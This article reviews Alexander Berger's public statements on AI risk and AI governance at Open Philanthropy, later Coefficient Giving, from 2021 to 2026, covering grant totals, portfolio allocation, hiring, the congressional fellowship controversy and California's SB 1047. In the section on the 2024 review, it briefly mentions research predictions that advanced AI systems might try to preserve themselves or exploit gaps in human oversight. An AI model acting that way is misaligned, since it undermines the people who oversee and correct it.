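# Alexander Berger's statements on AI risk and AI governance at Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving, 2021 to 2026

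## Berger's role and the reviews of 2021 and 2022

Alexander Berger is the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, a US philanthropic adviser and funder called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. Its staff study possible causes, look for organisations worth supporting and recommend grants to donors. Most of the money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Good Ventures has no employees. It relies on Open Philanthropy's research and recommendations, as Open Philanthropy's *Governance* explained, though it decides what to fund. Berger's yearly totals therefore count grants "recommended".

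Open Philanthropy divided its causes into two portfolios. Global Health and Wellbeing (GHW) covered global health, scientific research, farm animal welfare and some economic policy. Global Catastrophic Risks (GCR) covered AI, biosecurity and efforts to bring more people into both fields. Until 2023 the GCR portfolio was called Longtermism, after the view that whether to take an action should depend largely on its effects on the far future. Staff judge a GHW grant by roughly how much it improves health or wellbeing worldwide, and a GCR grant by how much it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that endangers billions of people, according to Open Philanthropy's *Our Global Health and Wellbeing and Global Catastrophic Risks Grantmaking Portfolios*.

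The AI work in the GCR portfolio has a technical side and a governance side. Technical AI safety is research on measuring what AI systems can do and making them behave as intended, for example by training a model to refuse dangerous requests. *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, by Berger's colleague Luke Muehlhauser, defines AI governance as the norms, policies, laws, processes, politics and institutions that will affect what AI does to society, inside companies as well as governments. A rule on when a company may release a model is one example. Muehlhauser cared most about "transformative AI", software that would affect the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. He acknowledged that it is hard to know which policies help. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the danger, or it might let states with lower safety standards take the lead.

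### Who ran the AI work

Berger joined GiveWell, a research group that looks for the most cost-effective charities, in July 2011 as its fifth employee, according to the EA Forum's *Alexander Berger*. He was also a founder of Open Philanthropy, which grew out of a GiveWell project. Holden Karnofsky, another founder, led the organisation until June 2021, when he announced in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO* that Berger had been promoted to run it alongside him.

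The two men reported separately to the board and divided the work by portfolio. Karnofsky kept the grants on AI and biosecurity, the research behind them, and the effort to recruit people who wanted to safeguard the long-run future. Berger took global health (including the money for GiveWell's charities), science, farm animal welfare, criminal justice reform, and the search for new causes of that kind. Karnofsky said the change reflected how they already worked.

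This arrangement limits what the early documents show about Berger. Until March 2023 he did not oversee either sort of AI grant, except while covering for Karnofsky's parental leave in 2021, so statements about AI in documents that both men signed are probably Karnofsky's.

### Berger's comparison in 2021

The best source for Berger's own opinions in this period is *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*, a long 80,000 Hours podcast interview from July 2021. 80,000 Hours, whose largest funder was Open Philanthropy, gives career advice within effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for the best ways to do good. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked Berger to make the case for improving lives now over trying to steer the far future.

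Berger first pointed to the opportunities to save a great many lives now and to help change harmful policies. He also valued feedback, which lets funders see what works and do more of it. For example, randomised trials can show that a new type of bed net works 20% better than the old one, and funders then buy the new one. Berger said funding for campaigns against battery cages for hens grew more than tenfold because funders could see the early campaigns winning. Work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, offers much less feedback. A biosecurity funder can count the new sequencing machines in use, but nobody observes the underlying risk of extinction, so nobody can tell whether the machines reduced it. Berger did allow for intermediate signs of progress, such as successful hiring.

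Berger accepted more of longtermism than this suggests. He was "very sympathetic" to the idea that most of what matters morally lies in the far future, and he had "shockingly little sympathy" for people who dismiss the chance that humanity will last millions of years. But he doubted whether anyone can reason well enough about that future to act on it, so he was reluctant to go "100% all in" on longtermist causes. He preferred what Karnofsky had called cluster thinking, which means weighing many rough considerations and not letting any single argument settle the matter, however large the numbers involved.

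Berger called AI a looming change that could quite plausibly come this century. He was glad that Open Philanthropy spent money on it, but warned that it was not his area and that he might be badly confused about it. He also worried that the work could backfire. He cited a friend, the physicist Michael Nielsen, who thought that effective altruists' alarm about AI had helped bring about DeepMind and OpenAI and so sped up the technology. Berger did not endorse the claim, but he thought the effective altruism movement had not grappled with it. Muehlhauser described the same kind of uncertainty about regulation.

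His concrete examples of AI work were technical. He called practical safety research on existing systems "awesome", partly because researchers can see whether a fix has worked, though he said he found it odd that the world's most important problem should come down to training a language model not to swear. The conversation came closest to governance when Wiblin raised international relations and better decision-making in government, about which Berger was doubtful. He said he was happy that Open Philanthropy's grants on judgement and forecasting, which Muehlhauser handled, existed, but he could not see how a CIA analyst with better forecasting habits would prevent an AI disaster. He wanted somebody to write down the causal steps. He returned to his early scepticism in print in October 2025.

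However, Open Philanthropy had learned a good deal about US policy advocacy over the previous five years, mostly from causes in Berger's own portfolio. He remarked that those lessons, and some of the same people and firms, could help the longtermist side. This implies that GHW work was useful training for AI policy, although he did not put it in those terms.

Asked how he would divide the money, Berger favoured about half for each portfolio, within a range of 30% to 70%, but admitted that he had no good principle for choosing the number. He would have leaned slightly more towards longtermism if it had offered more causes and depended less on a single bet, or if there had been a scalable way to spend on it. At the time, he said, the longtermist team was "significantly underspending its budget because they don't know where to put the money". Berger, who was in charge of health grants, was therefore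 already content with a larger longtermist share than the organisation had managed to spend.

### Two reviews and a fall in assets

*Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, published on 12 May 2022, was the first annual review with Berger's name on it. He and Karnofsky reported over $400 million in recommended grants for 2021, compared with a forecast of over $200 million. They had announced $300 million of support for GiveWell's recommendations, up from $100 million in 2020. If the total includes all of that, over $100 million was left for all other causes, including AI.

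They named four grantees under AI. Two work on governance: the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that began at Oxford. Redwood Research received its grant for technical work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their designers want. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology received a grant for research on trends in AI and computing, which isn't clearly governance or technical alignment work.

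They then set a target for the whole organisation to roughly double its grants from $400 million to about $800 million in 2022, and to triple them to $1.2 billion by 2025. The staff would have to grow too. Open Philanthropy had made 27 full-time hires since the previous review, and it planned to make more than 30 in 2022 and over 100 within four years. It told applicants that the 2022 hires would bring the staff to roughly 80 by the end of that year. None of these targets had a separate figure for AI or AI governance.

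The money behind the plan shrank within weeks as share prices fell, including that of Meta, Facebook's parent company. In July 2022, *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022* (Berger and Favaloro, 2022) set that year's allocation at $350 million, down from a tentative $500 million. In November, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and longtermist projects lost another large funder. Karnofsky paused most new longtermist commitments, including those on AI, while his team worked out how much stricter to be in its grantmaking.

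In *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, Karnofsky (2023) described the method his team used. They ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months by value for money, sorted them into tiers, and asked how far down the list a sustainable budget would reach. Grants worth about 40% of the money would have cleared the new bar outright, and about 70% under some conditions; Karnofsky gave 55% as a single estimate. He still expected longtermist funding to hold steady or rise, because so many good projects now lacked a funder. Governance grants faced the same bar as technical ones, and he gave no breakdown between them.

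Berger wrote the next review, *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, alone and published it on 10 May 2023. He reported over $650 million in recommended grants for 2022, the organisation's largest year so far. This was a rise of around 60%, well short of double. He expected over $700 million in 2023 but dropped the longer target and no longer had a definite goal for 2024 or 2025. Open Philanthropy had hired 38 people in the year since the last review, against a plan of more than 30 for 2022, and Berger expected to hire more than 20 more over the following year. Of the four vacancies he listed, two were in biosecurity and none was in AI.

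His AI highlights included one governance grantee, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for its work on AI policy and governance. Redwood Research appeared again, along with a group of unnamed projects on understanding and aligning deep learning systems. Both lists were selections, so little can be inferred from the drop from two governance grantees to one.

Neither review gives a total for AI governance or an amount for any AI grant. The lists of highlights give amounts only for grants to GiveWell's charities, so the omission was not specific to AI. Amounts for individual grants were public elsewhere. Open Philanthropy's grants database lists $2,537,600 for GovAI under Potential Risks from Advanced AI, a heading that also covers technical research. A reader who wanted a governance total would have had to sort the entries by hand and guess the governance share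 of the mixed ones, because many of the grants supported several kinds of work, as Muehlhauser noted.

The reviews contain just as little argument. In the review of 2021, Karnofsky and Berger gave reasons for expanding their work on American land use, winding down most of their work on macroeconomic policy and doing little more on immigration. On AI governance, they gave only links to an essay by Muehlhauser and a question-and-answer session about a technology policy fellowship. In a newsletter two weeks after the review of 2022, Open Philanthropy (2023) identified Muehlhauser as programme officer for AI Governance and Policy and announced his list of 12 tentative policy ideas for reducing existential risk from AI. Berger had mentioned neither him nor the proposals in that review.

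Berger did raise the balance between the portfolios. He wrote in a footnote that roughly 70% of all funding through 2022 had gone to GHW areas and 30% to longtermist ones. These shares are cumulative, so they don't show the split for 2022 alone, and the 30% covers biosecurity and community-building as well as AI. As he had told Wiblin, a shortage of good opportunities had held longtermist spending down. Since then, the longtermist programmes had become able to absorb more money, and the organisation's available assets had lost almost half their value over 2022, so spending more on one portfolio more clearly meant spending less on the other. Berger promised to reconsider the allocation and to have a "house view" by the end of 2023, a process that led to more work on catastrophic risks.

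Berger also reported that Karnofsky had gone on leave on 8 March 2023. Karnofsky (2023) explained in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* that he feared transformative AI might arrive within the decade, which he thought less likely than not but "too likely for my comfort", and that he believed he could do more about it directly than by making grants. He meant to start with safety standards, under which AI companies would commit not to build or release systems that a set of tests had shown to be too risky. Companies would hold themselves to the standards at first, and governments might enforce them later. This work is AI governance by Muehlhauser's definition. Berger's short account of it is the closest the review of 2022 comes to explaining why such work matters, though it concerns a colleague's career and not a grant.

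A reader commenting on Karnofsky's announcement asked whether longtermist giving would fall with a "non-longtermist" in charge. Moskovitz replied that this oversimplified Berger's thinking. He added that he thought existential risk was underfunded even without longtermist reasoning, both because FTX's money was gone and because he now expected advanced AI sooner. He expected the giving to increase. In July 2023 Berger became the permanent sole chief executive, which Karnofsky (2023) announced in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy*. Emily Oehlsen took over GHW, and Karnofsky stayed on as Director of AI Strategy until April 2024. When Karnofsky left, Berger (2024) credited him, in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, with leading the organisation to put substantially more weight on global catastrophic risks than it had at the start.

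## The review of 2023 and the case for spending more on catastrophic risks

Berger published his "house view" on dividing money between the two portfolios on 27 March 2024, in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger 2024). He announced that Open Philanthropy would aim to roughly double its spending on global catastrophic risks over the next few years, provided that the extra grants cleared the stricter cost-effectiveness bar (the minimum expected good per dollar) that Karnofsky's team had set after the collapse of FTX.

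The goal covered AI, biosecurity and field-building together. Berger gave no starting amount, final year or separate figure for AI governance. He also announced no new split to replace the cumulative 70/30, and wrote only that the plans stayed within the range Open Philanthropy had publicly described over the years. Staff had begun the review at the end of 2022 to advise Tuna and Moskovitz. Berger noted that the couple, especially Tuna, now took a closer interest, so some decisions that staff would recently have made alone would reflect their input.

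The argument for doubling has three premises, which concern Open Philanthropy's own assets, the money available from other funders, and AI itself.

### Falling assets and the cut for GiveWell

By early 2024 Open Philanthropy's available assets had regained about half of what they lost in 2022, but were still around 25% below their level at the end of 2021. Berger argued that a loss like this should mainly reduce health spending, because health grants tend to offer similar value per dollar, so many of them sit just above the bar for funding. GCR grants vary much more, with some far above the bar and others so far below it that Open Philanthropy would not fund them anyway.

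Suppose a funder can choose among ten health grants and ten catastrophic-risk grants, each costing $1 million. On a common scale of how much good they do, the health grants score 95, 97, 99 and so on up to 113. The catastrophic-risk grants score 5, 10, 20, 40, 80, 150, 300, 600, 1,200 and 2,400. With $15 million, the funder sets the bar at 90 and pays for all ten health grants and the best five catastrophic-risk grants. If the budget drops to $10 million, the bar has to rise to 105. The five grants that no longer qualify are all health grants, so health spending falls by half when the budget falls by a third.

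In this example, the catastrophic-risk budget stays the same. The fall in assets therefore supports giving that work a larger share of the total, but is not by itself a reason to double the amount spent on it.

Berger's evidence that GCR grants are more spread out in cost-effectiveness is also weak. To explain the mechanism, he referred readers to a 2022 post in which he and Favaloro scored grants by comparing each dollar with a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Their illustration used two health causes. The first $10 million for a bed-net charity might score 1,100 and the next $10 million might score 1,000, while research on malaria treatments might drop from 2,000 to 500. A large share of recent GCR spending had fallen below the new bar in Karnofsky's ranking. Either many of those grants were close to the old bar, as health grants supposedly are, or the bar had risen a lot.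 Karnofsky didn't publish the size of the increase, so outsiders can't tell which.

Open Philanthropy had already announced the main cut in 2023. It committed $300 million to GiveWell's recommendations over three years, or $100 million a year, down from $350 million in 2022. It had tentatively planned to give $500 million in 2023 alone (Open Philanthropy, 2021). It also raised its bar for health grants from a score of between 1,100 and 1,200 to slightly over 2,000, which means buying a year of healthy life for about $50.

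The cut fell on GiveWell partly because it had other donors. GiveWell expected to raise about $421 million from them in 2024, compared with about $117 million five years earlier, so those donors would pay for many of its best programmes and Open Philanthropy's money would go to programmes closer to the funding bar. Another reason was that Open Philanthropy had already promised its programme officers about 75% of the money it expected to spend on its other GHW programmes in 2024. GiveWell welcomed the grant in *Open Philanthropy’s 2023-2025 funding of $300 million* but said it was still short of funds for the opportunities it expected to find.

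Open Philanthropy's reasons for the cut included growth in GCR opportunities, the fall in assets and its own new health programmes. It named no sum that moved from one portfolio to the other, so the cut should not be treated as a transfer to AI. The same mechanism can also increase health spending. In July 2026 the organisation expected far more money in future, so it lowered the health bar to about 1,000 and raised that year's GiveWell allocation to $1 billion, according to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026).

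When Open Philanthropy posted the review on the EA Forum, one reader objected that Berger had weighed GHW against GCR but had said nothing about the division between people and animals inside GHW. The reader estimated that campaigns for chicken welfare do 680 times as much good per dollar as the health bar requires. That number depends heavily on how one compares a chicken's suffering with a person's, but a funder that wants the same return on the last dollar it spends on each cause has to make that comparison in some way. The staff member who replied only pointed to an earlier comment by Oehlsen.

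### The gap that FTX left

The FTX Future Fund, through which FTX's founder Sam Bankman-Fried made grants, had supported some of the same GCR organisations as Open Philanthropy. Before FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy's staff predicted that the fund would eventually give tens of billions of dollars to the field, a forecast Berger called very wrong in hindsight. When the staff removed that money, their estimate of future philanthropic funding for GCR work fell by more than half.

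When a field has less money, each additional dollar should do more good, because funders tend to pay for the best projects first. Where Open Philanthropy lacks clear data, it assumes returns are logarithmic. If F is the total funding and k is a constant, the good done is k × ln(F), so every doubling of the money adds the same amount of good. The value of one more dollar is the slope of that curve, k/F. If expected funding falls from 100 to 45, the slope rises from k/100 to k/45, so the next dollar does about 2.2 times as much good.

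This premise supports spending more, not just protecting what was there, but the size of the effect depends on how the good done is assumed to rise with funding. If it rose with the square root of funding, the same fall would make the next dollar only about 1.5 times as valuable. Most of the lost money had also only been forecast. The Future Fund never gave tens of billions, so Berger was largely correcting an earlier overestimate of what the field could expect from another funder.

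Berger nevertheless kept the higher bar, because he wanted to avoid the "rashness and profligacy" of the FTX years. His example was Open Philanthropy's grant to buy Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford meant to support people working on catastrophic risks. The grant would not have met the new bar, and Open Philanthropy had asked the owner, the charity Effective Ventures, to sell the venue. Berger thought he should have objected at the time, given the damage to effective altruism's reputation. As co-CEO he had decided it "wasn't my place", which fits how he and Karnofsky divided their work.

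### What had changed about AI

Berger treated the new prominence of AI as a more complicated consideration. Open Philanthropy chooses causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability (how readily money can bring about progress), and he went through each.

On importance, Berger said that continued rapid advances had led him "to expect more transformative outcomes from AI", so he gave more weight to avoiding bad ones. Some colleagues had already thought such breakthroughs likely and were less surprised. In 2021 he had disclaimed any expertise on AI, but he now used his own view of it to justify a budget.

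The press now regularly discussed catastrophic risks from AI, but Berger still saw little philanthropic money going towards reducing them, apart from his own organisation's.

Berger found the clearest change in tractability, and his evidence for it all came from governance: new legislation, high-level international meetings, the AI safety institutes of the United States, Britain and Japan, and politicians' willingness to consider a much wider range of policies. Earlier in the review, he had credited Open Philanthropy's grantees with a "sometimes modest" part in the events of 2023. The Center for AI Safety had organised a statement, signed by many leading researchers, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Other grantees had contributed to Britain's AI Safety Summit, to President Biden's executive order on AI, and to a meeting of Chinese and American scientists,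 the first International Dialogue on AI Safety.

Berger's preferred examples in 2021 had been technical, so this was the first annual review in which AI governance was part of his case for spending more. The events are evidence that governments had become willing to act, but not that the resulting policies reduced the risk of a catastrophe. Berger had described this feedback problem in 2021.

### Could the spending double?

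Berger estimated that the number of GCR opportunities above the bar had grown by around 50% a year over the past few years as more people entered the field, but he added that preliminary evidence pointed to a recent slowdown. At 50% a year, the number doubles in about 1.7 years (ln 2 / ln 1.5), well within "the next few years". Doubling takes about three years at 25% and more than seven at 10%. The plan could therefore still work if the growth rate halved, but not if it collapsed. If growth stalled, Open Philanthropy would have to lower the GCR bar or move the money to another area. Berger had not decided which, and he promised to revisit the allocation before the end of 2026.

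A lack of money was probably not the obstacle. When Karnofsky set the new bar in January 2023, he calculated that longtermist spending could roughly double before it was on course to use up the available capital within about 20 years. He conservatively assumed that longtermist work would receive 30% to 50% of Open Philanthropy's funds.

Staffing was a tighter limit. Berger admitted that GCR grantmaking had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022 while GCR programme staff had only doubled, so each was handling, on average, at least 3.5 times as much money. He concluded that he had hired too slowly and that the organisation had missed opportunities as interest in AI rose. In 2023 GCR expanded mostly by hiring, and grants had not yet increased much.

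The same figures show that grants can grow much faster than staff for several years, though grantmaking becomes somewhat less careful. In its hiring announcement of 29 September 2023, Open Philanthropy (2023) described its GCR teams as "pinched". It said they had turned down promising projects because they lacked time to investigate them, and were probably allocating tens of millions of dollars less well than they could with more hours of work.

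In Open Philanthropy's *AMA* (2023), a question-and-answer session about the hiring round, a reader listed 22 roles: three in AI governance, four in technical AI safety, eight in biosecurity, five in field-building and two in research on GCR priorities. A member of the biosecurity team warned that these numbers reflected each team's needs at the time, so they are a poor guide to priorities.

The three governance jobs were for a generalist grantmaker, a specialist in US policy advocacy, and a specialist in technical tools for governance, such as security features on AI chips that would let regulators monitor their use. Open Philanthropy's job listing gave amounts for governance alone, which Berger's reviews did not. The AI governance and policy programme aimed to distribute more than $100 million in grants a year, and the new advocacy specialist would probably direct $10 million to $30 million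 in the first year. These were aims rather than totals spent, but they suggest a much larger ambition for governance than a reader could infer from Berger's review.

Muehlhauser explained in the same session why the governance team was so small. For a few years after he took over the work in about 2019, the team's strategy kept shifting, and he didn't want to hire people into jobs that might disappear. He called this a mistake and wished he had begun to expand the team by 2021 at the latest. Even after three recent hires, everyone on the team was overbooked and constantly turning down opportunities.

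By March 2024 Berger expected ten to fifteen hires from the round, across all the GCR teams. He worried that they would be too junior and planned to recruit more senior people. In November he advertised for a permanent head of the whole portfolio, a job Howie Lempel had held on an interim basis since early that year (Berger 2024, *Open Phil is hiring a leader for all our Global Catastrophic Risks*).

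One reader of the review found the doubling goal "wildly conservative" for AI. From a brief look at recent grants, the reader estimated that Open Philanthropy had spent at most $150 million on technical and governance work on AI risk in the past year. Twice that would be under 2% of the more than $20 billion that the reader thought it could eventually spend. Yet many of the people who had studied the question most closely expected AI of roughly human ability within ten years, and some within five. An employee replied that spending was low mainly because the organisation lacked staff and was not finding enough qualified candidates for its AI jobs. The reader answered that the organisation could, in theory, give away more money per hour of staff time.

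The employee's reply suggests that Berger's condition for the doubling, finding enough grants above the bar, was incomplete, because a good project doesn't receive a grant if nobody has time to assess it. For AI, at least, the goal depended as much on hiring as on the supply of projects.

### Criticism of the influence on AI policy

The hiring round coincided with the most serious public criticism of Open Philanthropy's governance work. Politico reported in October 2023 that the organisation was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) set out the findings in a Fortune article, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer was directing Congress's inquiry into AI regulation, and each of his three main allies on the subject had a fellow working on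 AI or a closely related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently helped unveil a plan for licensing AI and whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for two congressional committees involved in writing AI rules.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains and places such fellows, usually for one or two years. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* noted that Open Philanthropy was Horizon's initial funder and had also been an early backer of OpenAI. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* put the seed funding at $2.9 million. The arrangement was legal because a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay for fellows in government.

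Many of Politico's sources nevertheless saw a conflict of interest, because a funder with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic was paying for people who advised on rules for those companies. Critics also feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term dangers and away from more immediate rules that would constrain the industry. That would benefit the companies even if every fellow was sincere. Lazzaro names the offices but no provision that a fellow wrote or blocked, which is stronger evidence that the fellows had access than that they changed policy.

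Some people within effective altruism made nearly the opposite complaint. A commenter in *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, an online discussion of the report, cited the activist Holly Elmore, who had written that the movement's institutions avoided funding public campaigns for a pause in AI development because they feared losing influence.

Berger replied in the review, without naming the fellowship. He welcomed hard questions about the incentives of everyone in the policy debate, including Open Philanthropy, and wanted more funders to join the field. He also argued that the organisation supported a wide range of opinion. One paper by its grantees found that language models could help untrained people develop new pathogens, and another found that current models did not increase the risk of a biological attack. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security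 opposed the Biden administration's semiconductor export controls, while several researchers at another grantee, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supported them.

These examples are good evidence that Open Philanthropy didn't impose a single policy line. They don't answer the charge about priorities, or reassure a critic who wanted Congress to start with discrimination or consumer protection, because the disagreements are mostly about how large the catastrophic risks are, how fast AI will advance and what to do about it. Berger also didn't address the alleged conflict of interest. He conceded a good deal about the extent of Open Philanthropy's influence, since he believed that policymakers would have been slower to act without its efforts to build the field. Its staff had sometimes done more than make grants. In the question-and-answer thread, a member of the AI governance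 team, writing in a personal capacity, recalled that colleagues had spent time finding more signatories for the extinction statement before its publication.

Some EA Forum readers were sceptical of Berger's wish for more funders. One alleged that Open Philanthropy had promised a grant to an AI safety project and then reduced it by exactly the amount that another donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, had offered. The reader soon withdrew part of the story, having mistaken the order of events, and accepted that nobody had broken a promise, but still thought it unhealthy for AI safety to depend on one overwhelmingly dominant donor. Other commenters saw a difficult coordination problem. If Open Philanthropy subtracts every dollar that another donor contributes, that donor only saves Open Philanthropy money and has little reason to give. An Open Philanthropy employee could not identify the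 case but agreed that the organisation should not fully offset other donors' money once it had agreed to fund a project.

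## The review of 2024 and its verdicts on AI policy and technical research

Berger published his next review, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger 2025), on 6 March 2025. A year earlier he had found governments newly willing to act on AI risk, but he now called the year's progress on policy "disappointing". He called technical safety research "increasingly fruitful". He gave spending figures for the technical work but not for governance.

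Berger opened the review with six highlights. Only one was about AI risk, and it covered mentorship programmes that produce technical researchers. He discussed governance in a later paragraph, which named one grantee, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks and forecasts AI development. Epoch supplies evidence that policymakers can use, but Berger did not credit it with changing a policy.

### An open call for governance projects

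The main news in that paragraph was the governance team's first request for proposals, an open invitation to apply for grants. In Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals*, staff asked for work in six areas:

- technical AI governance, such as tests of what models can do, security for model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and rules on computing power;
- policy development, which means working out government proposals in enough detail for policymakers to debate and implement them;
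- frontier company policy, such as incident reporting, outside audits and "red lines" for the leading AI companies;
- international AI governance, including cooperation between the most important states;
- law, including liability and antitrust;
- strategic analysis and threat modelling, which covers how soon transformative AI might arrive and how it could cause a catastrophe.

Staff excluded governance work without major relevance to catastrophic risk, so the review contains little about AI's everyday harms.

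The team set no total budget. It typically preferred to start a new grantee on $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. On 16 October 2024 it added that strong applications had overwhelmed its staff. It kept the call open but warned that it would now reject some proposals it would previously have pursued. In his review, Berger reported the launch but not the overload.

### The backlash against regulation

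Berger gave three examples of governments losing interest in AI safety. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have protected whistleblowers at AI companies and required developers to assess risks before deploying a model. The US Senate's AI Insight Forums and SAFE Innovation Framework, both from 2023, led to no meaningful AI legislation in 2024. France hosted the successor to the AI safety summits in Britain and South Korea, but renamed it the AI Action Summit and sidelined discussions of safety.

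The Senate example is also relevant to the earlier criticism of Open Philanthropy's fellows, since some of them worked for Chuck Schumer's allies in that effort. The fellows evidently did not get catastrophic-risk rules through Congress. But Congress didn't pass stricter rules on the industry either, which is consistent with the concern that the fellows would distract it from those rules.

Berger also described a more explicit and better organised lobby against safety regulation, and said, "I didn't predict this degree of countermobilization against safety in advance." In hindsight, he attributed part of it to the growing economic and strategic importance of AI investments, and to safety warnings becoming more prominent while no large public harm had occurred. He was unsure how much of the opposition was inevitable, and wondered whether "avoidable oversteps from safety advocates" had contributed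 and whether the AI safety community could have prepared better.

In a footnote on Open Philanthropy's website, Berger wrote that the original version of the California bill seemed to have mobilised at least some thoughtful and influential opponents. He also thought that opposition from open-source advocates had been damaging, and that safety advocates could perhaps have avoided it with a different approach, given how much open-weight models had benefited safety so far. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, so safety researchers can study its internals without the developer's help, but other people can remove its safeguards.

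Berger did not describe the alternative approach he had in mind or say whether any of his own grantees had overstepped. The second omission matters because the Center for AI Safety's action fund cosponsored the bill, and Berger had praised the Center's statement on extinction a year before.

The bill was SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. According to *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*, a discussion on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, the original version required developers of the most advanced models to give reasonable assurance that the models would not contribute to large-scale harm, and it would have covered a growing share of AI development over time. The podcast's host had nevertheless been inclined to support that version, seeing it as a good-faith attempt to put the burden on the leading companies without slowing practical use of AI much.

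Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, was among the bill's most prominent critics. He objected in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* that developers would be liable for major crimes that other people committed with their models. A company that publishes its weights cannot control what others do with them, so liability makes publishing riskier. Ball predicted the "gradual death of frontier open-source AI". He conceded in his newsletter post *SB 1047 is Amended* that if models became too dangerous to release openly, and a large company was willing to release them anyway, the amended bill would be among the lightest ways to prevent the harm. But he thought that this was "manifestly not the world we live in today".

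Supporters explained the defeat differently. After the veto, a statement from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, defended the bill as common-sense protection against cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, weapons of mass destruction and automated crime. The AI policy newsletter Transformer, in *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, attributed the veto to industry pressure on Newsom, despite public support across the political spectrum. If that is right, gentler advocates might have lost too. One supporter's account, *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, adds that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed the bill. But the writer thought the union's letter made it sound willing to back almost any bill against AI, so the endorsement is weak evidence that people outside the safety community shared that community's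 fears.

Berger's suspicion about open source has some independent support. *Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary* reports that many start-up founders at a party celebrating the veto were genuinely worried about the bill's effect on open source. Advocates might have won over some of them with clearer protection for people who release or adapt open models. Ball would have been harder to persuade, since his remaining disagreement was about how dangerous AI was.

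The debate also became more divided along group lines. The law professor Kevin Frazier said on a Lawfare podcast that support for the bill had become a "litmus test" for belonging to the AI safety community. Kohler and Klaus (2024) concluded in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that advocates should tailor their next efforts to the divisions the bill had exposed.

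Wiener later wrote a milder bill, SB 53, which centred on transparency. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. This is the best evidence for Berger's view that the design of the first bill did harm. It isn't conclusive, because the second bill drew on independent recommendations that the first one lacked, and technology companies still lobbied quietly against it. The wider opposition continued after SB 53 was signed, and President Trump issued an order discouraging state regulation of AI.

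### Fifty million dollars, "too slow"

Berger was more critical of Open Philanthropy's approach to technical research. It had committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety projects in 2024. He now thought that this rate of spending was "too slow", that the organisation should have expanded earlier, and that it was "playing catchup".

One reason he gave was that qualified senior people were hard to hire. Ajeya Cotra, who had managed the technical grants, decided in 2024 to focus on tracking AI capabilities and planning for the possible arrival of transformative AI within a few years. Open Philanthropy tried and failed to hire a senior outsider with extensive technical experience to replace her. Peter Favaloro, who had written with Berger about the GiveWell allocation, took over late in the year.

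The other reason was disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants. Berger thought Open Philanthropy had been slow to see how AI progress was changing the likely returns. Researchers had long predicted, for example, that an advanced system might try to preserve itself or exploit gaps in human oversight. With more capable models, they could test such predictions directly and try out remedies. Berger called the early evidence suggestive but not conclusive. His enthusiasm fits the preference he expressed in 2021 for work with visible results.

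Favaloro agreed on the EA Forum that a shortage of technical grantmakers had held the work back, but he added that when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. More grantmakers would not solve that problem by themselves, though they could encourage researchers to start new projects.

Open Philanthropy tried to do this with an open call, *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which sought research on the risk that AI systems might pursue goals nobody gave them and accepted applications until 15 April 2025. Staff expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, an annual rate of about $96 million, which is nearly twice the 2024 commitment. They said they could spend substantially more if the applications were good enough, and described the call as partly an experiment to find out how much demand there was.

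Berger announced no comparable expansion for governance. He did not say that he had lost faith in policy work or moved money from it to technical research. The technical expansion also shows little about the relative size of the two programmes, because the starting level of spending is public for only one of them. In 2023 the governance programme had aimed to distribute more than $100 million a year, twice what the technical programme committed in 2024, so it may have needed less expansion.

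It may also have fallen short of that aim. In the governance call, staff estimated that all philanthropy motivated by catastrophic AI risk came to less than $200 million a year. They expected the other philanthropists they advised to give more than $50 million of it in 2024. Subtracting that sum and the $50 million for technical research leaves less than $100 million for Good Ventures' governance grants, its AI field-building and everyone else's giving. But these estimates are rough and may overlap, so we can't tell from them how much went to governance.

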